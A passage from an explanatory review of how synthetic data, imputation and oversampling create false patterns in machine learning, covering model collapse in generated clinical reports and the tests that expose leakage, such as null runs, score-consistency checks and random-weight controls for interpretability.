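Finite sampling cannot explain such a fast loss. In the earlier table, a word that occurs ten times in the original data has only a 2.4% chance of disappearing within four generations, and fractures must appear in far more than ten of 216,307 chest X-ray reports. A more likely cause is the way the models wrote the reports. He and colleagues used common settings that restrict each choice to the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose that at a given point in a report, real radiologists write "fracture" 1% of the time and "normal" 99% of the time. Under this rule the model always writes "normal" there, so the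 next generation's training data never contains "fracture" at that point.

He and colleagues did not vary these settings for the reports, so it is unknown how much the settings contributed to the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did vary a related setting, the temperature. A lower temperature makes a model favour likely words more strongly. When they replaced the data, the error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

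### Patterns that came from the copying

The copying also added patterns. In the real X-ray reports, 88% of those that mentioned pneumonia also mentioned effusion (fluid around the lungs), and 71% mentioned consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. By generation 4, the reports mostly retained only pneumonia, effusion and an enlarged heart, with much simpler links between them. A researcher who mined these reports would find a tidy set of relationships that reflects the generator more than the lungs. The percentages for the real reports also need caution, because He et al. counted words and do not describe any check in this analysis for phrases such as "no pneumonia or effusion", which would link the two conditions in patients who had neither.

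The models also became better at predicting their own output. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 X-ray reports per generation, generation 4 had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own synthetic reports and 211.5 on real ones. A perplexity close to 1 means the model was almost certain of every word, which is easy when the reports are nearly identical. As with the tumour microbes, held-out test cases would not reveal the mistake if they came from the same contaminated records. A developer would see the score improve and credit the model with a better command of clinical language.

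In the glaucoma experiment, the vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 different words. A standard measure of variety would have shown a large improvement, but He and colleagues found that the new words were mostly irrelevant to medicine. Terms for the types of glaucoma, which doctors need to choose a treatment, became 78.5% less frequent. The growth may have come from the generator's mild penalty for repeating words, which would push it towards unusual ones. The cause is uncertain because the model, the language of the specialty and the number of records also differed from the other experiments.

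The instructions for patients leaving hospital also seemed to improve while becoming less useful. The model received each patient's diagnoses and medicines and wrote what the patient should do at home. Over the generations, the number of medical terms in the output more than tripled because the text became much longer. Useful advice, such as when to take a medicine or return for a check-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words. Almost none of the generated text still overlapped with the patient's information.

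The share of men rose from 53% in the real X-ray images to 70% in generation 4 of the generated ones, and ages narrowed towards middle age. Common conditions such as an enlarged heart remained about as frequent, while pneumonia and consolidation became much rarer. Researchers who treated such images as a sample of patients might conclude that chest disease mostly affects middle-aged men.

### Reports that reassure

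R2GenGPT received the same 9,781 real chest X-rays in every generation, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. It could have used the images to correct its errors, but the reports still became nearly identical. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% in generation 0 to 0.9%, or about 90 different reports, in generation 4. The vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94.

False reassurance, where a report gives no acute findings although the X-ray showed a critical one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection fell from 83% to almost zero for effusion, and to below 10% for consolidation, fluid in the lung tissue and an enlarged heart. The model got worse by leaving out real findings, while the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%.

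Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. He and colleagues write that the share of X-rays the model classed as normal rose from 40.1% to 95.2%, but a caption puts the starting share at 60%. They also report that the share of reports identifying a collapsed lung rose from 34.2% to 95.2%, which contradicts the rise in normal reports. A stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) in almost every report could explain both increases, if the program counted the word and ignored the "no". The false-reassurance rate also seems low for a model that calls 95% of X-rays normal, and it may be a share of all reports, not only those for patients with a critical finding. These problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but not its direction, since vocabulary, uniqueness and detection all fell steeply.

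To test how useful the text was, two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, until they were clinically acceptable. They didn't know which model generation had produced each one. The first of the four generations was trained on real summaries.

| Generation | Text the physicians changed | Generated text they kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1, trained on real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
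| 2 | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 87.6% | below 22% |

The first row shows that the chain started from a weak model, whose summaries needed more than half their text rewritten even with real data. A better model might lose information more slowly. The difference between the first two generations is also small for a sample of 25 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the first generation's figure runs from 46.9% to 66.7%, which includes the second generation's 65.4%.

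### Which remedies worked

He and colleagues tested three remedies on chains of GPT-2 models, each trained on 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. The first mixed in real reports. The second used more synthetic reports, rising from 10,000 in generation 1 to 25,000 in generation 4. The third used embeddings from another language model to keep the synthetic reports most similar to real ones and to favour unusual real reports, which are more likely to contain rare conditions.

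| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports, generation 4 |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, in growing amounts | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.19 |
| 25% real, with selection | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

The model trained only on real data had a perplexity of about 5.4, so by this measure even 25% real data prevented most of the loss. It did not restore the variety of the output. With 25% real data and no selection, the generated reports contained only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 in the chain without any real data. Selection raised the number to 93, which is still very small.

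Using more synthetic data did not help. This is consistent with the proof by Xu and colleagues that fast-growing samples prevent collapse, because the proof concerns random error, which larger samples reduce. They also found that biased estimates require even faster growth. If a generator never writes "fracture", increasing its output from 5,000 to 25,000 reports adds no mentions of the word.

With 25% real data, each generation trained on 1,250 real reports and 3,750 synthetic ones. He and colleagues do not report an important control, the performance of a model trained on the 1,250 real reports alone. If that model also reached a perplexity of about 8, the synthetic reports contributed nothing and the remedy was simply to use real data. A test with images points in this direction, since adding 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones gave no consistent improvement in diagnosing real patients.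 Classifiers trained on 5,000 synthetic X-rays did worse than those trained on 5,000 real ones for most conditions, with an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures and effusion.

Adding real data gave mixed results for the image generator. Half real data brought the share of men back to 52.6%, close to the original. The age distribution was no closer to the original with 25% real data than with none, and it remained clearly distorted even with 75%. More synthetic images left the ages about as distorted and raised the share of men to 74.2%.

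### How close this is to a real hospital

The main experiments are a worst case. After generation 0, each model learned to produce reports, notes or images only from the previous model's output, although some models still received real inputs, such as X-rays. In a hospital, old notes stay in the records, and doctors are supposed to correct generated drafts before signing them. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual. They doubt that checking will solve the problem, because fluent and confident text can pass a hurried review, but they did not test this. Their two physicians were asked to correct every summary carefully, and they rewrote most of the later ones.

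The mixtures are closer to practice, but all contained at least 25% synthetic text in every generation. If the relationship that Dohmatob and colleagues found for linear regression also held here, cutting the share from 25% to 5% would reduce the lasting part of the error by a factor of 25.

Even a single round of generation can remove information. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, a paper on hospital documentation, describes generated notes that add diagnoses without enough evidence and drop qualifiers, such as how certain a diagnosis is or when a symptom began. It cites a comparison in which discharge summaries written by language models read well but contained more errors than those written by physicians. If "possible early pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" in a note, a model later trained on that note will learn from a more definite diagnosis than the doctor made.

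The most important missing number is the amount of generated text in real records. He and colleagues cite surveys in which 31.5% of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical use and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. A hospital where one department drafts letters with a language model counts the same in these figures as one where every doctor does, so they do not show what share of notes a model wrote or how much of each note a doctor changed. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, which warns of the same feedback loop, is a theoretical paper without patient data. He and colleagues recommend that hospitals permanently mark generated text in the record, keep a minimum share of verified human notes in any training set, and require a clinician to approve whatever reaches a patient. Marking generated text would also let researchers measure how much of it the records contain.

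## Ways to detect a manufactured pattern

In most of the cases so far, the researchers tested their models on held-out data, but this did not reveal the problem. Other tests would have revealed it, though none would have worked in every case. This section illustrates several of these tests with the 1,000 intensive-care patients from the section on missing values, of whom 112 died and 400 had their lactate measured.

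### Running the analysis on data without a signal

A null run repeats the whole analysis on data that contain no signal. Researchers usually shuffle the outcomes among the patients, then fill in missing values, balance the classes, choose the features, train and test as before. The AUC should be about 0.5. A single run can differ from this by chance, so they repeat this many times. If 3 of 99 shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(1 + 99) = 0.04.

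The random-label experiment on preterm birth was a null run, and its score of 0.95 showed that oversampling had been done before the split. A null run also detects imputation that uses the outcome. Suppose an analyst fills each missing lactate value with the average lactate of patients who had the same outcome. When the outcomes are shuffled and the gaps refilled, the two groups' averages still differ slightly, so each filled-in value reveals the patient's shuffled outcome. A decision tree then classifies the 60% of patients with a gap correctly and does no better than chance on the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.92 for random outcomes.

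Shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. Suppose a researcher cuts each woman's recording into ten segments and splits the segments randomly between the training and test sets. The null run reveals this error only if all ten of a woman's segments get the same shuffled outcome, because a classifier that recognises her can then label her test segments correctly. If the researcher shuffles the outcomes segment by segment, recognising her doesn't help, and the score is 0.5.

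A null run also has to include the researcher's choices. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that, on average across 2,047 data sets, choosing the best of ten random seeds by test score raised the AUC by 0.045, and choosing among models in the same way raised it by 0.040.

Shuffling the outcomes breaks their link to everything else, including technical differences between hospitals. If the tumour researchers had shuffled the cancer types, their classifiers would probably have scored about 0.5 and passed the test, because cancer types would no longer have matched sequencing centres. A test that kept the true cancer types but removed the microbes exposed the problem. Researchers who suspect a technical difference therefore need a null run with real outcomes and empty or random measurements.

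### A model that knows only what is missing

For gaps in a hospital table, the test is to replace every measured value with 1 and every missing value with 0, then train the same kind of classifier on the result. In the lactate example, a classifier trained only on whether each patient's lactate was measured has an AUC of 0.78. If a model that also uses the lactate values scores about the same, those values add little.

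This test would be useful for the three near-perfect kidney-disease models, but a high score from the gaps would not prove that those models used the gaps, because the blood values may contain the same information.

Filled-in values can reveal the outcome even when a model using only the locations of the gaps scores 0.5. For example, if the outcomes are shuffled and each gap is filled with the average for its outcome group, the locations of the gaps are random and don't predict the outcome, but a model using the completed table reaches an AUC of 0.92.

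### Checking the order of the steps

Any step that calculates something from several patients, such as averaging to fill gaps, scaling, feature selection or oversampling, should come after the split into training and test data. In cross-validation, it should be repeated for each fold using only the training patients. All of a patient's records should also be on the same side of the split. The *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* cites a study by Yagis and colleagues in which splitting brain scans by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 30% to 50%.

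*Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* compares the two orders on social media posts. When the researchers cut the posts into chunks and oversampled before the split, an XGBoost model had an average F1 score of 0.960 across six classes, against 0.686 for logistic regression. When they split first, the scores were 0.670 and 0.658, so most of XGBoost's lead had come from the wrong order.

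Careful researchers make this error too. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* re-examined a model based on gene activity in the mother's blood and concluded that using the whole data set to choose the genes had probably inflated the model's results. The researchers who did this re-examination had made the same mistake in their own validation study, and noticed only when a reviewer of an earlier submission pointed it out.

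Some violations matter much more than others. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran five of them on eight data sets, comparing each with a correct version that used the same split and classifier. One of them, target encoding, replaces a category, such as the patient's hospital, with the average outcome in that category. The table gives the average inflation of the AUC in points of 0.01.

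| Error | What reaches the model | Inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | Test outcomes | 2.42 |
| Feature selection before the split | Test outcomes | 1.93 |
| Copies of a fifth of the test cases in the training data | Test cases with their outcomes | 1.52 |
| Scaling before the split | Test measurements | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with the median before the split | Test measurements | −0.11 |

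The category Sharma encoded was random, so all of its apparent value came from the leak. The leak inflated logistic regression's score by 5.87 points with about two cases per category. With 50, the inflation fell to 0.61 points because each test outcome had less influence on its category's average. Copied test cases raised the AUC of random forests by 2.55 points but that of logistic regression by only 0.65.

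Roth's results agree for steps that only estimate something like an average from all the data. Those steps changed the AUC by at most 0.005 in nine conditions. Neither result shows that every kind of imputation is safe. Sharma deleted values completely at random and filled each gap with the column's median, which reveals almost nothing about any one patient. A program that predicts each missing value from the other columns, including the outcome, can reveal a great deal.

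Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* identifies several errors in research on predicting civil wars, including imputing training and test data together. After the Princeton researchers corrected the errors, complex models did no better than logistic regression. They add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. Two of the studies had reused a data set that was already imputed, so checking whether their own code imputed the data before splitting it would not have revealed the problem.

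*A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers appendicitis in children, also notes that such leakage often can't be seen in the published description. When the code is public, software can search it for leakage. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* gives applying SMOTE before the split as its example of one kind of error. Roth cites a program by Urban and colleagues that follows the training and test data through a researcher's code. About 93% of its warnings were correct, but this figure doesn't measure how many errors it missed.

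### Counting the real patients in the test set

Every case in the test set should be a real person, but the 52 preterm cases that Fergus and colleagues tested were not all real. Anyone with the data can count the real cases, and a column that marks each row as real or synthetic makes this easy.

Testing on real patients at their natural frequency also reveals inflated risks if the researcher compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. This test does not reveal every leak, because the classifier may have trained on artificial neighbours of the test patients, and real patients can have filled-in values. Scoring the fully measured patients separately avoids the filled-in values, but in the lactate example these patients are much sicker than the rest, so their score does not apply to everyone.

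### Checking published scores by arithmetic

Readers of a paper usually have neither the data nor the code, but they may be able to check whether the reported scores are possible. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) develops a method for doing this, and *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes the software. The software needs the scores, the precision to which they are rounded and a description of the experiment.

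The method works because accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and similar scores all depend on two whole numbers, the numbers of positive and negative cases that the classifier got right. Suppose a test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases, and a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.4894. A classifier that got 81 positives and 850 negatives right would produce all three scores. If the reported accuracy were 0.8474, no pair of whole numbers would fit, and the program would report an inconsistency.

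For scores averaged over cross-validation folds, the program also has to consider how the cases were distributed among the folds. Fazekas and Kovács used this version on one of the eleven preterm-birth studies. That study reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five folds. It mentioned increasing the number of preterm cases to 244, but did not make clear whether the artificial cases were also in the test folds.

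A reader can do a rough check by hand, because accuracy in a single test set is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of cases in each class. With 38 preterm and 262 term cases, accuracy would be (38 × 0.9139 + 262 × 0.9733)/300, or about 0.966. With 244 preterm cases and the same 262 term cases, it would be 0.9447, which is exactly the published figure.

Averages over uneven folds need not follow this formula, so Fazekas and Kovács tested all 918 ways of distributing 38 preterm and 262 term cases over five folds. None could produce the three scores, but with 244 preterm cases they found a distribution that could. The mlscorecheck software now includes a ready-made check for this database, and its *Preterm delivery prediction from electrohysterogram signals (TPEHG dataset)* demonstrates the check on the same scores.

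An inconsistency proves that the scores do not match the assumed procedure, but it does not show why. When Fazekas and Kovács checked highly cited papers on skin lesions, some mismatches looked like typing errors, and one paper used an unusual definition of its scores.

The method also has blind spots:

- It cannot test an AUC, which depends on the ranking of the cases and not on counts of right and wrong labels.
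- In a very large test set, almost any rounded score is possible.
- Errors that leave the number of test cases unchanged, such as selecting features on all the data, often produce perfectly possible scores.

### Training again without the synthetic data

Another test is to rerun the same pipeline without the synthetic rows, then with a different generation method, amount of synthetic data or random seed, and compare the scores and feature rankings on the same real test patients. Some change is normal, so it helps to first measure how much the rankings vary when only the seed changes.

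In such a comparison on the hospital records from poorer countries, age lost its first place in the ranking after SMOTE but kept it with records from a generator. Adding synthetic patients also changes the class sizes, which can alter a ranking by itself, so a model trained with copies of real patients or class weights is a fairer reference than one trained without balancing.

Deleting data raises a similar problem, because it also leaves the model with less to learn from. The phi-1 developers could have measured the effect of the smaller dataset by deleting the same number of exercises at random and retraining.

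Adetunji and Oyewusi tried five sets of features from the uterine recordings and got AUCs between 0.483 and 0.500, so their finding of no signal did not depend on the choice of features. But a result that holds under every variation may still be wrong, because different methods can share an error. In the Californian housing data, for example, several imputation methods ranked the same wrong feature first.

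### Going back to the raw measurements

Researchers should be able to trace the values of each top-ranked feature to their source. For each one, they count how many values are real measurements, look for values that many patients share, and check whether the raw measurements differ between the groups. These checks would have exposed the shrimp virus that identified adrenal cancer as an artifact. In the lactate example, a plot of the column would show 600 patients at exactly 3.0.

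This test fails when the raw data are wrong. The tumour researchers' raw counts already included human DNA, so comparing the normalized values with them would not have revealed that error. The test also doesn't work for a feature that matters only in combination with others.

Language models have no table of features to look up. The nearest equivalent is data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often confuse two versions of this task. One estimates what would change, on average, after reshuffling the data and training again. The other estimates how each example affected one particular model, given the order in which the model saw the examples. Either could trace a model's preference for wolves to the lists of numbers that caused it, but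 only a record of who wrote the lists would show that a teacher model had produced them.

### Data from another source

Replication is the most demanding test, because a pattern created by processing one data set should be absent from independent data. Two examples are the newly written school mathematics problems and the mouse study's comparison of two sequencing technologies.

The second data set must also be prepared independently. Suppose two hospitals each lack half of the same measurement, and both fill the gaps with regression predictions. This inflates the correlation by the same factor at both hospitals, so the exaggerated figure replicates.

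A failed replication is also ambiguous, because the pattern may be an artefact or patients at the second hospital may differ from those at the first. Running the complete analysis at both hospitals on measured values alone, as far as missing data allow, can help to distinguish these explanations.

### A classifier for synthetic data

A researcher who still has the synthetic rows can train a classifier to separate them from the real ones. The comparison should be within a class, for example synthetic stroke patients against real stroke patients, because otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise stroke instead. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out rows means the classifier found no difference. A high AUC means it can tell the two apart, and SHAP can show which features it uses to do so. If those features also rank highest in the clinical model, their importance there may be an artefact of the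 synthetic data.

SMOTE leaves several marks that are easy to find. It can give categories fractional values, such as a sex of 0.37. Its synthetic records are less spread out than real ones, and in a table with 100 unrelated variables, the distance from the class average could be enough for an AUC above 0.9. They also lie on straight lines between real records, which Ganev and colleagues used in their privacy attack.

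A recognisable mark on synthetic records does no harm if the clinical model ignores it. Exact copies of real patients are more dangerous, because they cannot be told from the originals and leak the most information when a copy and its original fall on opposite sides of the train-test split. Testing whether synthetic records can be told from real ones should therefore never replace checking that the data were split before those records were generated.

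### Networks with random weights

The equivalent of a null run for a tool that reads a network's activations is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested very many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

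The paper proposes giving the network new random weights, applying the same method and repeating this with many random networks. The p-value follows the same formula as in a null run, so 20 random networks can at best give 1/21, or 0.048. The researchers tried this with 100 random networks for each of three probing tasks:

- Probes on BERT, an older language model, had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the same layer in random networks.
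- Probes for parts of speech, again on BERT, were significantly better than in random networks only in the middle layers.
- Probes on a small Pythia model had to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network first represents each word, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly and ended clearly above the random ones.

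Random layers scramble the words of a text without erasing them, so a probe can still pick up "wonderful" or "awful". The result for BERT therefore means that comparing a probe's score with guessing wrongly attributes to the network information that was already in the text. It doesn't mean that BERT's layers contain no information about sentiment.

Similar findings go back to at least 2016, when Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Adebayo and colleagues, who found in 2018 that maps of the pixels behind an image classifier's decision could still look plausible after they randomised its weights. It also cites Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features from random language models. Scoring the features automatically does not solve the problem, according to the title of *Automated Interpretability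 Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

Another check is to retrain with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model uses.

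Random networks would probably expose the "urgent" probe, because its cue is a single word and should survive random layers. They would not expose a generator's subtler habits, such as a more anxious tone in dangerous conversations, if only a trained network represents tone. They also would not cast doubt on the invented biographies, because rewriting had created a real link between name and employer in the trained network. For such cases, the control has to vary the training text, as Allen-Zhu and Li did.

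### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers who build their own data can compare an explanation of a model's output with the truth. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) build images, tables and time series from separate parts. They remove one part at a time without leaving a trace and define that part's true importance as the resulting change in the model's output. They found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

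Their definition concerns what the model uses, which they distinguish from what really determines the outcome. By this definition, an explanation that named the shrimp virus was correct, because the classifier did use that column. An explanation method could therefore score perfectly on a benchmark that uses this definition and still repeat every error in the data.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made by adding up known features. The 16,384 features are directions in a space of only 768 dimensions, so they overlap. Some features tend to occur together, and others occur only if a broader one is present, as "dog" requires "animal". The autoencoder receives only the sums and has to recover the features.

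None of the tested designs did this perfectly. One type, matching pursuit, exploited the overlap between the true features to rebuild the activations well without learning those features. On real language models, where nobody knows the true features, researchers could mistake good reconstruction for evidence that a design had learned them.

The benchmark is itself synthetic. It assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction and adds the directions together, the same assumption on which sparse autoencoders were built. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call the benchmark a lower-bound test. A method that fails under these ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real network, but a method that passes may have succeeded only because the data were made to suit it. The researchers also report that several known weaknesses of autoencoders on real language models appear in their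 data, which makes the benchmark more credible.

### How common the errors are, and what researchers report

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists papers affected by leakage. The list is still updated on the Princeton site, and by May 2024 it had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found errors in 156 of 171 papers. The list can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because it includes only fields in which someone looked for problems and found them.

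Reviews of a single subject give better estimates of how common leakage is. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review of work on tears in the body's main artery, found that 25 studies (62.5%) had selected features or imputed values before the split. Sharma's results suggest that the harm varied greatly among these studies. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found data leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models in computer security. In its own experiment, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised the F1 score of programs that find security flaws by 0.08 to 0.11.

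Reporting guidelines are meant to make such errors visible. According to *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, items 5 to 12 of TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, require researchers to describe their data sources, their preprocessing and how they divided the data. Princeton University's *REFORMS* is a checklist for any science that uses machine learning, agreed by 19 researchers. The Princeton site also offers "model info sheets", on which researchers argue point by point that their model has no leakage. According to the site, these sheets would have exposed the errors in all the civil-war studies, but they cannot prevent false claims, and others can verify the claims only if the analysis is reproducible.

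*Ten key considerations* advises imputing missing values in the training and test data separately. This keeps the two sets apart, but it fills one test patient's gaps using the other test patients, and a doctor with a single new patient has no such group. Adetunji and Oyewusi instead learned the imputation rule from the training data and applied it unchanged to the test data, which is closer to actual use.

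Nearly all the tests are easier if someone records which data are synthetic when the data are made. Nagano and colleagues have an exact record for their mixed photographs. They have no such record when an image generator edits a photograph, so they compare the pictures before and after and count strongly changed pixels as generated. This method can miss small changes. For a clinical table, an exact record needs one extra column that marks which rows are synthetic and a second table that marks each value as measured or filled in.

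### A checklist for one clinical pipeline

Suppose a hospital wants to predict death among the 1,000 intensive-care patients, fills in the missing lactate values and uses SMOTE to balance the classes. The steps below are in the order they would be done, each with the test that would fail if that step went wrong.

1. **Save the raw table** and record which rows and values are real. If this record is missing, nobody can trace a feature back or count the real patients later.
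2. **Set aside 200 patients**, with all of a patient's hospital stays on the same side. If stays from one patient are on both sides, a null run that gives them all the same shuffled outcome will score above 0.5.
3. **Learn how to fill the gaps from the other 800**, without using the outcome. If the analyst used each patient's outcome, the null run will score about 0.92. If the only mistake was to take a plain average over all 1,000, no test here is likely to detect it, but it will do little harm.
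4. **Train a model on the gaps alone.** If it scores 0.78 and the full model scores hardly more, the lactate values deserve little of the credit.
5. **Oversample the 800 only.** They include about 90 deaths, to which SMOTE adds about 620. If the analyst had balanced all 1,000 patients first, a fifth of the enlarged table would contain about 178 deaths, more than the 112 that occurred. Counting reveals this immediately, and a reader may find it from the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.
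6. **Test on the 200 real patients and compare predicted risks with deaths.** Balancing multiplies the odds of death by about 7.9, so without a correction the average predicted risk will be far above 11%.
7. **Train again with class weights instead of SMOTE, and with other seeds.** If a feature is important only with SMOTE, a classifier that separates synthetic deaths from real ones may show why, for example because it relies on the same fractional values for sex.
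8. **Look up the top features in the raw table.** A constant that replaced 600 missing lactate values will show up here.
9. **Repeat the entire analysis 99 times with shuffled outcomes**, including every choice of features, settings and seeds. If the choices relied on test scores, the shuffled runs will average more than 0.5.
10. **Test the finished model at another hospital**, preferably one that measures lactate in everyone. A model that learned from the doctors' decisions to order the test can pass the null run and still fail here.
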